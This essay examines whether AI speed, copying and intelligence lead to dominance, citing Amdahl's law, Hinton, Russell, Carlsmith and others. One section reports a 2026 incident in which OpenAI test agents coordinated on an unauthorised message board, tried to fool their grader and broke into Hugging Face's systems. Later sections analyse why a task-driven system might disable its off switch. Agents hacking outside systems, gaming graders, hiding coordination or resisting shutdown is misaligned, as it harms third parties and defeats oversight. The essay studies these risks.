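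Extra thinking time also helps only if the thinker can use it. Hutter mentions programs that keep improving their answer as they get more computation, but no amount of thought improves on perfect play in noughts and crosses. Chess has perfect play too, but no computer is powerful enough to calculate it, so a faster machine can keep getting better. GPT-6 Astra gained little from extra thought on the ARC-AGI-3 games once its software preserved its memory. Hutter concludes that it is not easy to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence, and I agree. If two programs give identical answers and one is faster, most people would hesitate to call it more intelligent, although it would look more intelligent in a competition with a time limit.

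### When a tenth of the work has to wait

Bostrom (2009) writes in *Superintelligence* that human brain power is arguably "the chief rate-limiting factor in the development of human civilization". If so, faster minds should greatly speed up that development, but only until something else becomes the limiting factor.

At 50 times human speed, a year's thinking takes 7.3 days. Now suppose a project takes people a year, and a tenth of that time is spent waiting for something that thought can't hurry, such as cells growing in a dish. The waiting still takes 36.5 days. The other 328.5 days shrink to 6.6, so the project takes 43 days, which is only about 8.5 times faster. Computer engineers know the general formula as Amdahl's law:

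overall speedup = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

Here w is the share of the original time spent waiting, and s is how much faster the rest becomes. However large s gets, the speedup can't exceed 1/w.

| Share spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 50 times faster | 100 times faster | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 100 | No limit |
| 1% | 9.2 | 34 | 50 | 100 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.2 | 10 |
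| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

In the 43-day project, waiting takes 85% of the time. Doubling the speed of thought from 50 to 100 times would save only about three more days, while halving the wait would save 18. A country of geniuses would presumably put most of its effort into shortening the wait.

Amodei rejects the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world in days, because building hardware and growing cells take time. But he also thinks intelligence can find ways around many delays. Researchers might learn from cells in a dish what they now learn from live animals, or choose their experiments better and need fewer of them. Some delays are also partly bureaucratic. The mRNA vaccines for COVID were approved in nine months, much faster than usual, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. Many projects can also run in parallel, so delays limit how soon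 each one finishes more than how many finish in a year.

Amodei forecasts that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years, a speedup of about ten times. If the only change were that thinking became 50 times faster, then by the formula this would be possible only if waiting took up no more than about 8% of the time. That seems far too low for biology, where he says animal experiments can take months and human experiments can take years. So the forecast must depend mainly on something other than faster thinking.

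Amodei thinks that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise that it could edit genes. The delay came from nobody seeing the connection, not from waiting for an experiment to finish, and the same biologists working faster might still have missed it. This is evidence that the quality of researchers matters, but also their number, since more people looking would have helped.

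Some delays are harder to get around. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes two that come from his work. Their example is self-driving cars, which have to fail in real conditions before developers can learn from the failures. Developers must wait for that data, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

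In chaotic systems such as the weather, even a huge increase in computing power may help very little because, as Amodei notes, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the useful forecast by only ten days.

### How fast AI works now

The speeds people quote for AI are often for reading and writing, where models do best. In the enthusiast's run, GPT-6 Astra took 24 hours to complete the puzzle game Portal. Most people finish it in a few hours the first time, so the model was several times slower than a person at that task, even though it could have read the game's script in seconds.

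The port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, is a much more impressive case. Porting means adapting existing software to a new language or system. With one engineer supervising, AI agents produced 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 a day. They worked through about 50 workflows, which are sequences of automated steps.

Suppose a programmer could port 200 lines a day. She would need almost 2,700 working days, or more than ten years, so the agents were about 240 times faster. But this figure combines the agents' speed with their number. If all 50 workflows ran side by side the whole time, each produced about 970 lines a day, only five times as many as she would. If they also worked around the clock while she worked eight hours a day, each was only about 1.6 times faster per hour. The totals would be the same, though, if the workflows ran one at a time, in which case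 each was 240 times faster than she was.

Even so, the case shows that AI can do years of a certain kind of work in days with very little supervision, and for many purposes the customer won't care how. But this work is favourable to agents because the original program already does what the new one should do, so they can compare the two without asking anyone. They can also divide the code among themselves. In the formula, w is close to zero. Designing a product that nobody has seen before involves much more waiting, mostly for other people.

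Evidence from ordinary software development points to a larger w. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, according to a September 2026 article from MIT's Sloan business school. Downloads did not rise to match. If we treat the 180% increase as a 2.8-fold speedup in coding and the 30% increase as a 1.3-fold speedup overall, the formula gives a w of about 0.64. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%.

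This calculation is rough because the 180% is a maximum, more activity is not quite the same as faster work, and developers may have put more into each release. The study also covers people who use AI for only part of their job, so it doesn't show what would happen if AI took over reviewing, testing and planning as well. Those steps might then speed up, and w would fall. Flat downloads would be harder to fix this way, because potential users would still have limited time to try the software.

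## Hinton's argument from copying, and 1,200 agents at work together

Amodei's country of geniuses would be large because a company can train one model and then run millions of copies of it. Geoffrey Hinton thinks copying also gives machines a way of learning that people can't match. He told The Diary Of A CEO that this changed his mind about the danger of AI.

### The argument in steps

Hinton, in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, sets out the argument briefly, and the interview fills in the details:

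1. A digital model is a list of numbers, its weights. Any suitable computer that runs the same instructions on the same weights has the same model.
2. Thousands of copies can therefore study thousands of different sets of data at once.
3. Each copy works out how its weights should change. The copies then average the changes, so each one benefits from data that it never saw.
4. People can't do this, because every brain is wired differently and one person's connection strengths would be useless in another's head. They have to put what they know into sentences.
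5. If somebody destroys the computers but keeps the weights, new computers can run the same model. A person's knowledge dies with the brain.

Suppose two copies both have a connection of strength 2.4. The text one copy reads would raise it to 2.6, and the text the other reads would leave it unchanged. After averaging, both have 2.5, although only one read anything relevant.

This requires digital computers to use a lot of energy and to be manufactured very precisely. Hinton describes an alternative, which he calls mortal computation, in which cheap, low-power analog hardware learns to exploit its own quirks, as a brain does. Such a machine could pass on its knowledge only by having a younger machine imitate its outputs, a process Hinton calls "slow and painful". He concludes that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge.

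### Checking the numbers

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information and that people are lucky to exchange 10 bits a second. Copies of a model can share information by averaging a trillion weights, which he puts at trillions of bits a second, so he calls them "billions of times better" at sharing. His figures give a larger advantage, since a trillion divided by 10 is 100 billion.

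The figure of trillions is plausible. A trillion weights at 16 bits each come to 16 trillion bits. A fast link in a data centre might carry 400 billion bits a second, so it would need 40 seconds to send them all. A hundred links in parallel would need less than half a second.

But most of those bits give the other copies no new information. Suppose a copy has read 100,000 sentences since the last exchange. By Hinton's estimate they contained about 10 million bits, and the changes in the copy's weights can't hold more information about the sentences than that. A person speaking at 10 bits a second would need a million seconds, or nearly 12 days, to pass on that much. The copies need 40 seconds over the single link, so they are 25,000 times faster. That is still an enormous advantage, but far smaller than a factor of 100 billion.

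The copies could send one another the sentences much faster than the weights, but averaging the weights saves them the work of studying those sentences.

### How much each copy learns

Ferenc Huszár, a machine learning researcher, points out in an essay on mortal computation that the advantage of copying depends on how much each learner gets from an example. If a person learns as much from one example as a network learns from a thousand, then a thousand copies of the network that pool their learning perfectly only match her.

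Hinton's best evidence favors chatbots in one way and people in another. He says pooling is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. Someone who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would get through about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. A model trained on 10 trillion words, a plausible number for a large one, is trained on about 3,800 times as many. No person could know as much about as many subjects. But no person needs nearly that many words to learn to write well or to reason, so people seem to learn much more from each word.

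Averaging also has diminishing returns. When copies study similar data, each one's proposed change is a noisy estimate of the best change, and the noise in the average falls only with the square root of the number of copies, so a hundred copies give an estimate ten times as precise as one copy's. If only one copy in a thousand comes across a rare fact, its change counts for a thousandth of the average. The copies also have to exchange their changes often, because networks whose weights have become very different may store the same knowledge in different places, and averaging them can ruin both.

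The claim about immortality needs a smaller correction. In *Hinton*, the blogger the gears to ascension (2023) suggests that analog hardware could be scanned and a copy then trained to imitate the original, which would preserve more than imitation alone. The copy would be inexact but might be good enough. A digital model survives only if somebody keeps the file and chooses to run it. People's knowledge can also outlive them, in books and in their students, though a new reader has to learn it again.

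### What copies share in 2026

Developers use Hinton's mechanism in training. Many copies of a model process different data at the same time, and the training software combines their changes into one set of weights.

This sharing mostly stops when training ends, because developers generally freeze the weights then. A million copies in use share everything that training gave them, but anything one copy discovers afterward reaches the others only as text. A developer can train a later model on records of what the copies did, which may eventually pool some of their experience, but Hinton's argument leaves out this delay.

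### Twenty attempts at the same problem

Copies can be useful even if they never learn from one another. If each attempt at a problem has a 10% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. But if whatever makes one copy fail makes them all fail, the chance is still 10%. Several patterns between these two extremes also give an average success rate of 10% for a single attempt.

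| How a model gets its 10% average | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 10% chance on every problem | 10% | 41% | 88% |
| A 20% chance on half the problems, none on the rest | 10% | 34% | 49% |
| A 50% chance on a fifth of the problems, none on the rest | 10% | 19% | 20% |
| Certain success on a tenth of the problems, none on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Real models fall somewhere in the middle. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a model up to 250 attempts at each problem in a set of real programming problems. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. If its chance of success had been 15.9% on every problem, 30 attempts would have been enough to solve 99% of them. More copies helped a great deal, but 44% of the problems were still unsolved after 250 attempts.

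Someone also has to pick out the attempt that worked, which is easy for a program with automatic tests but much harder for a legal argument. A vote among the copies doesn't help if most of them make the same mistake.

Even different models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors. Copies of a single model presumably share even more of their mistakes.

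This sameness extends to questions without a right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 1,250 answers were variations on "time is a river" or "time is a weaver." A thousand copies asked to brainstorm may therefore produce far fewer than a thousand distinct ideas.

### Teams against single agents

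Copies that communicate can also divide up a job. In 2025 Anthropic reported that a lead agent with several helpers did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's internal test of research tasks. But it said such systems use about 15 times as much text as an ordinary chat, so part of the gain probably came from doing more work.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by giving single agents and several kinds of team the same tools and the same text budget, across 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research different questions at the same time. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

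### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, without being asked to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well an AI can exploit software flaws. OpenAI says it intends most of its agents to work in isolation, although some runs let one agent delegate work to others. Its technical report adds that agents had already found unexpected ways to communicate in May. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

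*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the agents worked together. The investigation, for METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, covered the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack.

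It began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a message asking for ideas. Some of the tasks in the test were in fact impossible, by mistake. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the message board. Most of them later tried to fool the test's automatic grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to try to find out how the grader worked.

Statements here about what the agents "wanted" or "believed" are based on their written reasoning. The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but they did not check the results carefully. Ninety-seven agents showed an interest in the grader, 25 were following another agent's assignment, and 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. An agent could be counted under more than one reason.

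### How the agents divided the work

The first agent on the board soon met another with the same task and a much larger budget, and sent it a file of notes. The second agent became a manager. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and agents that received them often passed parts of the work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with the manager.

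Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several results that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a very long time. This is plausible, since many of the results depended on agents taking risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. But nobody tested this by running a single agent for comparison.

The agents also invented rules as they went along. They named an owner for a shared file, asked others to hold off while they worked, and allowed vetoes. When one owner stopped responding, another agent looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown, and took over when no one vetoed it. The owner later came back and thanked it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began digitally signing important messages. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures,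 and the group sent 429 signed messages during the period investigated.

### Disagreement and sacrifice

The rules did not always work. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before carrying out a risky plan, and nobody answered in time. Others ignored requests to hold off, and one complained that somebody "reckless or malign" had changed its work.

Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments for the group, often after a recruiting agent had pressured them. Many of these volunteers expected the grader to disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose. One that still had a large budget asked whether it was giving up its chance of success, then decided that its chance might already be close to zero. Another agent calculated that the risk to its own task outweighed the benefit to the others, and cancelled its experiment.

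Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined it, and very few refused. Many wrote that it was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. The investigators describe one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out. Another kept using stolen access but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. The group also dropped a plan to email a real researcher under a pretext, after one agent asked the others for their consent.

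### A mistake that everyone shared

The group wasted much of its effort. Within hours, its members found a way to cheat that would have earned full marks. They didn't use it because they had read a paper about the test and inferred that the grader would check how they got their answers. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to defeat this check, which Wijk and colleagues understand was not part of OpenAI's version of the test.

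A reader on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, pointed out that the mistake was reasonable because the published version of the test does include the check. But the mistake still shows the weakness of relying on similar minds, since the agents had the same document and drew the same conclusion from it.

The agents did better when their experiences differed. Some of the machines they ran on restarted without warning, and an early theory was that the machines were short of memory. The group dropped this theory after other agents reported restarts with plenty of memory free. When one agent predicted the time of the next wave of restarts, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong.

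Similarity also had advantages. Agents often seemed to understand messages too short for an outsider to follow, perhaps because they were the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and the second version caught on.

### How far to trust the account

The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long, and relied heavily on AI to read them. They mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident. Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity and an unreleased OpenAI model for most of the rest. The investigators could not run experiments on the unreleased model because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. OpenAI also chose the period and the questions, and could remove non-public information from the report.

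Some readers on LessWrong argued that nobody should call such a report independent. That criticism seems too harsh for the basic facts, since OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate how many of its agents had misbehaved. It is stronger for explanations of why the agents cooperated. Wijk and colleagues caught an AI analyst misleadingly describing one agent's deceptive act, and they may have missed other cases.

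Rao, in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, describes two opposite readings of the episode. In one, hundreds of agents founded a primitive machine civilisation. In the other, a company secured its systems badly and a program behaved predictably. Poor security may well explain how the agents got out, but it doesn't explain why they took on specialised roles or handed their notes to successors. The civilisation reading takes the agents' dramatic language too seriously. They learned to write from people, who have produced many stories about collectives and sacrifice.

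### One agent or many

Since July, people have usually called the group a swarm, though the word doesn't settle how many agents there were. A LessWrong post, *When models identify as a swarm*, notes that "swarm" suggests collective intelligence but also stupid or destructive behaviour.

Copies can share weights and still be separate agents. Identical twins share their genes but are two people, because they have separate experiences and can want different things. The agents on the board also ran on more than one model, so they did not all have the same weights.

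A better test is whether what one copy learns changes what the others do even when it sends them no message. Here it didn't, since the first agent had to write out its notes for its successor, and an agent that never saw a warning could not act on it. The agents also had to sign their messages to each other, which the parts of a person's mind don't normally have to do.

When a copy's interests conflicted with the group's, the agents bargained, hesitated and sometimes refused, as members of an organisation do. If each copy had cared only about the total score, recruiters would not have needed to pressure anyone.

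On this evidence, the group was many agents, organised loosely and quickly. Like a company, it could partly replace its members. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, probably because something outside the group ended their runs. All 11 agents identified as the main coordinators of the attack were gone by then. Activity fell sharply, but the next day a different agent was coordinating some of the remaining activity.

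Treating copies as one mind still makes sense for some purposes. A safety researcher who studies how one copy responds to an impossible task learns a lot about how thousands of others will respond. But to stop a group like this, an engineer has to keep the copies from communicating, which would be pointless if they were a single mind.

Copies that constantly averaged their weights, as Hinton imagines, would be harder to count. Each would soon know what the others had learned, so none would need to write notes for a successor. They might still do different jobs at the same time. Whether they counted as one agent would depend on whether they could keep separate goals long enough to disagree.

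### Whether copying makes a difference in kind

Copying a model doesn't make any single copy more intelligent. If the model can't solve a problem in any number of attempts, a million copies working separately can't solve it either.

Copying changes how ability spreads. It takes more than 20 years to raise and train a surgeon, and the next one takes just as long. Once a company has trained a model, it can have another equally skilled copy as soon as it has a computer to run it on. No human institution can do this, so it is fair to call it a difference in kind, though in how skill is reproduced and not in intelligence. Copying also reproduces every flaw, so a thousand copies may all fail on the same patient, whereas a thousand surgeons each have different weaknesses.

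Hinton's argument depends on more than this, because it is about copies that keep learning together. In 2026 that happens mainly in training, under a developer's control. If developers find a way to let copies in use keep learning and pool the results every day, every copy could know by the next day what one copy had discovered. The 1,200 agents had no such way to share learning, but they used a message board to organise hundreds of workers in about three days.

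## Whether greater intelligence brings dominance

A company that runs a million copies of a capable model has a large workforce, but we can't tell from its size who would be in charge. Hinton suggests, in his remark about the chicken, that AI systems much more intelligent than people would decide what happens to us. Other writers make the same comparison with gorillas and chimpanzees.

### From gorillas to machines

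Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this the gorilla problem. Hemphill's review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* quotes his observation that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally created the line that led to humans about ten million years ago. The problem, as Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes Russell, is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines with much greater intelligence.

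Put together, the main versions of the argument have five premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans dominate other species because humans are more intelligent.
2. People will build AI systems that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Greater intelligence will give those systems the means to dominate humans.
4. The systems will pursue large-scale goals of their own.
5. Those goals will conflict with what humans want.
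6. The systems will therefore gain control of humanity's future.

Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, gives the shortest version of the argument, as a reconstruction of Alan Turing's thinking in 1951. In this version, our power over the world comes from our intelligence, so machines more intelligent than us would be more powerful than us. It leaves out the machines' goals.

Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) presents the "second species" argument, so called because humanity might become only the second most powerful species on Earth. Ngo explains that intelligence leads to control by letting humans coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. He is most confident that people will build much more intelligent systems, and least confident that those systems will pursue large-scale goals. He grants that he may have imagined these systems as too human.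 He points out that humans succeeded partly because of their drive to survive and thrive, which intelligence alone would not have given them.

Common Dreams reported that in December 2024 Hinton asked how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and could think of hardly any except a baby controlling its mother. He appeals to a general pattern, whereas Russell and Ngo rely mainly on the history of one species.

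The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith is more guarded, and calls the comparison with chimpanzees "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to them. Chimpanzees also did nothing to steer human evolution, while people can choose how to train and use AI. He still thinks that building agents much more intelligent than humans is dangerous, because intelligent agents can transform their surroundings to suit their goals. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later raised it to more than 10%.

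The mice are a serious problem for the argument. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* adds that elephants are much more intelligent than moths but don't dominate them in any obvious sense. Across most of the animal kingdom, greater intelligence brings little control over other species. Humans are the exception, so the argument depends heavily on what made them exceptional.

### What toddlers and apes can do

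If humans dominate because each of us has a better all-purpose brain, even a small child might outdo an ape at most kinds of problem. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this on 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. They used physical tasks involving space, quantities and causes, and social tasks that involved learning a solution by watching someone, understanding gestures and working out what another person intended.

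| Share of correct answers | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |

The children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children did about twice as well on the social ones. Herrmann and her colleagues concluded that humans differ from chimpanzees early in life mainly in their skills for learning from other people.

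The comparison has limits. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children follow their gestures. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* describes later studies in which chimpanzees correctly anticipated what someone with a false belief would do, so the social gap may be smaller than it looked. The children were also toddlers, while the chimpanzees, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, were ten years old on average. A ten-year-old child would have done much better, but would also have had eight more years of learning from other people. Testing older children would therefore not show whether they did better because of their brains or because of what they had learned from others.

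Other animals do surprisingly well on these tests. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that 18 macaques and baboons performed largely comparably to apes. Ravens also did about as well as great apes, as the title of the raven study suggests. You couldn't tell from these scores which of these animals has the most power over the others.

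Learning from others may also make individuals more intelligent. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. Under the same zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems, as one would expect if species with more chances to learn from one another evolve better brains for solving problems alone.

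### Knowledge that nobody could work out alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success* that human power comes mostly from accumulated culture, the tools and methods that each generation learns from the last and adds to. One of his examples is the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills, who ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861 and lived partly on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate safely. Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 unless the cook prepares it properly. The explorers had not learned the full method, and both died. They were presumably no less intelligent than the local people, who had learned the method from their elders.

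Carlsmith cites Henrich for a similar point, that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

A little arithmetic shows how culture could matter more than cleverness. Suppose each generation invents a fixed number of techniques and forgets a fixed share of those it inherited. The stock grows until the number forgotten equals the number invented, at which point:

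techniques known = techniques invented per generation / share forgotten per generation

A species that invents one technique per generation and forgets half of those it knows will never know more than about two. If it forgets only 1% per generation, it will eventually know about 100. Better learning therefore multiplies the total by 50, whereas doubling the species' inventiveness would only double it.

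Human history suggests that individual brains are not the best explanation for human dominance. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and until about 12,000 years ago everybody lived by hunting and gathering. When farming began, there were probably only a few million people. Hunter-gatherers may have helped to wipe out mammoths and other large animals, so they had some power, but our species was a minor one for most of its existence. Brain size cannot explain why human power grew so much in the last few thousand years, because brains have been roughly their present size throughout.

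Intelligence was still necessary, since chimpanzees have had just as long and have not built cities. But the kind that mattered most was probably the ability to learn accurately from others, at which the toddlers in Herrmann's study were far ahead. The claim that humans dominate because they are more intelligent is therefore defensible if "intelligence" includes this ability and the claim is about human groups, but it is misleading when applied to one person and one gorilla.

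### Groups of machines

Henrich's case is less reassuring about AI systems because, unlike early humans, they don't have to start from nothing. A language model learns from human writing, so it begins with much of the knowledge people have accumulated. Computers also copy files almost perfectly, so AI systems could pass on knowledge with almost no loss. Copies could also pool new discoveries by averaging their weights, as Hinton describes. Ngo expects interactions among many AGIs, including replication and cultural learning, to matter in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence.

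So the argument still holds, but for groups of AI systems. One clever program may be no great threat to a government, just as one unarmed human was no great threat to the chimpanzees. Thousands of programs that share notes, divide up work and build on one another's results are more like the human groups that came to dominate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face did all of this within days. Carlsmith notes that the most powerful human actors have also been groups, such as countries and companies. These can do far more than any individual, but they still depend on human abilities and, to some extent, on human values, while a company staffed entirely by machines would not.

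One way to control a group of AI systems might be to limit how much they can communicate with one another, as one reader proposed in the discussion of *AGIs as collectives* (Ngo, 2020). This might make the group easier to understand, but it might also make the systems less capable, since the power of human groups depends on communication.

But the comparison with gorillas becomes weaker in one respect, because humans would share in the new culture and its power. Gorillas cannot learn from human engineers, whereas people can read what AI systems write, use the tools they invent and use some systems to check others, at least while people can still follow the work.

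### Clever people who work for others

Yann LeCun accepts that AI will one day be more intelligent than humans in every field, but thinks humans will stay in charge. In a post reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that dominance comes from a drive to dominate, which has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". The smartest person in a company is often not the boss, and LeCun expects people to design AI that resembles a brilliant employee with no wish to take over. He adds that AI would have no built-in reason to compete with humans for resources.

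In 2004 the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined results from 151 samples and found a correlation of 0.27 between intelligence and leadership, after correcting for the narrow range of intelligence in many of the samples. If both qualities follow a bell curve, the more intelligent of two people picked at random would also be the better leader about 59% of the time. That is better than chance, but LeCun is right that intelligence is far from enough.

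Such studies compare people with other people, and the difference between a human and a much more intelligent machine could be far larger. Similarly, weight may not predict the winner well among boxers in the same division, but it does when a flyweight fights a heavyweight. If the relationship between intelligence and leadership stayed linear over larger differences, someone five standard deviations more intelligent than a rival would be the better leader 84% of the time, and ten standard deviations would raise this to 98%.

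There is little reason to assume that leadership keeps improving with intelligence. In 2017 John Antonakis, Robert House and Dean Simonton found that ratings of managers' leadership peaked at an IQ of around 120. Perhaps people find it hard to follow somebody whose reasoning they can't understand. However, leaders need willing followers, while one group can dominate another without its consent, as humans dominate gorillas. Leadership studies are therefore better evidence about whether people would willingly hand power to an AI than about whether it could take power.

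LeCun's claim that intelligence and the drive to dominate are unrelated is harder to test. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes two explanations for why our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over the last few million years. In the Machiavellian explanation, individuals gained by outwitting one another, so intelligence and rivalry grew together. In the cultural explanation, larger brains helped because they let individuals learn more from others. Even if the Machiavellian explanation is right, the link between intelligence and rivalry would come from how humans evolved, and an AI with a different history need not have it.

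### Why power helps with almost any goal

In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell argues that self-preservation and acquiring resources arise as subgoals of any objective people give a machine, so it does not need a drive to dominate. A system will try to stay switched on because it can't complete its task if it is off. Hinton agrees. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’* (Rogelberg, 2025) quotes him as saying that smart AI will quickly develop two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control.

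Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if people leave it running, and a 10% chance of being switched off first. If it leaves the off switch alone, its chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If it can disable the switch without any risk, its chance rises to 90%. So if its only goal is to finish the task, it has a reason to disable the switch, whether the task is curing malaria or counting paper clips.

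Now suppose that trying to disable the switch might fail, and that people would then certainly shut the system down. Trying improves the system's chances only if the risk of failure is below 10%. A weak system would do better to leave the switch alone, while a more capable one might do better to try to disable it. Greater ability can therefore give a system a reason to seek power even if its goal stays the same. LeCun's argument leaves out this link between intelligence and dominance.

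LeCun and Russell agree about more than their exchange suggests. Russell accepts that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. In his example, a self-driving car will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver. They disagree about what follows from an ordinary goal, and Russell's view on that point has drawn several replies.

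The calculation assumes that the system has no goal except its task. A system that also had the goal of obeying people, or that would not tamper with off switches, could accept the lower chance of success. Russell works on such designs. In his 2024 talk, he describes machines that take into account their uncertainty about what humans want and, in the extreme case, would readily let people switch them off. A task can also be too limited for more power to help much. An agent that has to book a flight by Friday would gain almost nothing from controlling an airline and could lose a lot of time trying to.

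Another reply is that an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it. Carlsmith limits his version of the claim to agents that plan in suitable ways and understand what power would do for them. More money would help most people with almost anything they want, but few rob banks, partly because they might get caught and partly because they think it is wrong.

Russell's 2019 argument was about machines that pursue a fixed objective, and in 2024 he said that large language models do not work like this. Developers train them to imitate people, and he thinks they pick up human goals from this training, as when a chatbot tries to persuade a user to marry it. If so, an AI could acquire something like an urge to dominate without anyone building it in. But it could also pick up kindness and loyalty, which are just as common in human writing.

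Competition could have the same effect. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argues that AI systems will vary, that developers will copy the successful ones, and that systems with fewer ethical constraints will often succeed. A company whose AI has the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than a rival whose AI must never break it. After many rounds of copying, the most influential systems could be deceptive and power-seeking even if nobody wanted this.

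People do much of the selecting, which weakens this argument. They bred dogs to be tame because they had to live with them, and businesses will presumably avoid AI that steals from its owner. Selection gives less protection when the harm falls on someone other than the owner, because a company that profits from an AI's cheating may be slow to replace it.

### The baby in charge

Hinton's exception shows that instinct as well as intelligence can decide who serves whom. At the conference Rogelberg reports on, Hinton called the mother and baby "the only model we have" and concluded that developers should give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that superintelligent mothers would mostly want to keep the instinct because they would not want us to die.

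A baby and its mother are not quite the only model of a less intelligent party influencing a more intelligent one. The rabies virus has no intelligence, but it can make an infected dog bite, which spreads the virus. In both cases, evolution produced a specific way for the weaker party to affect the stronger one's behaviour. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Hinton stresses that evolution put a lot of work into the bond between mothers and babies, which depends partly on hormones.

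Hamilton's rule, a standard result in biology, explains why natural selection favoured the effort. Selection favours helping a relative when r × b > c, where r is how closely the two are related, b is how many more surviving offspring the relative has as a result, and c is how many fewer the helper has. For a mother and child, r is ½, so genes for helping will spread if b is more than twice c. For a human and an AI, r is 0, so this kind of selection would never produce help that leaves the helper worse off. Hendrycks expects that the ways altruism evolved in nature would not work for AI. Developers would have to create an AI's concern for humans deliberately.

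A baby also controls less than Hinton's phrase suggests. It can get its mother out of bed, but it doesn't choose where the family lives or what it eats. The mother does most of what the baby needs because she wants to, and she overrules it when she thinks she knows better, so the baby doesn't dominate her. Humans cared for in the same way might be safe and comfortable without having much say in their own future. Unlike the humans in Hinton's picture, babies also grow up and take over their own affairs.

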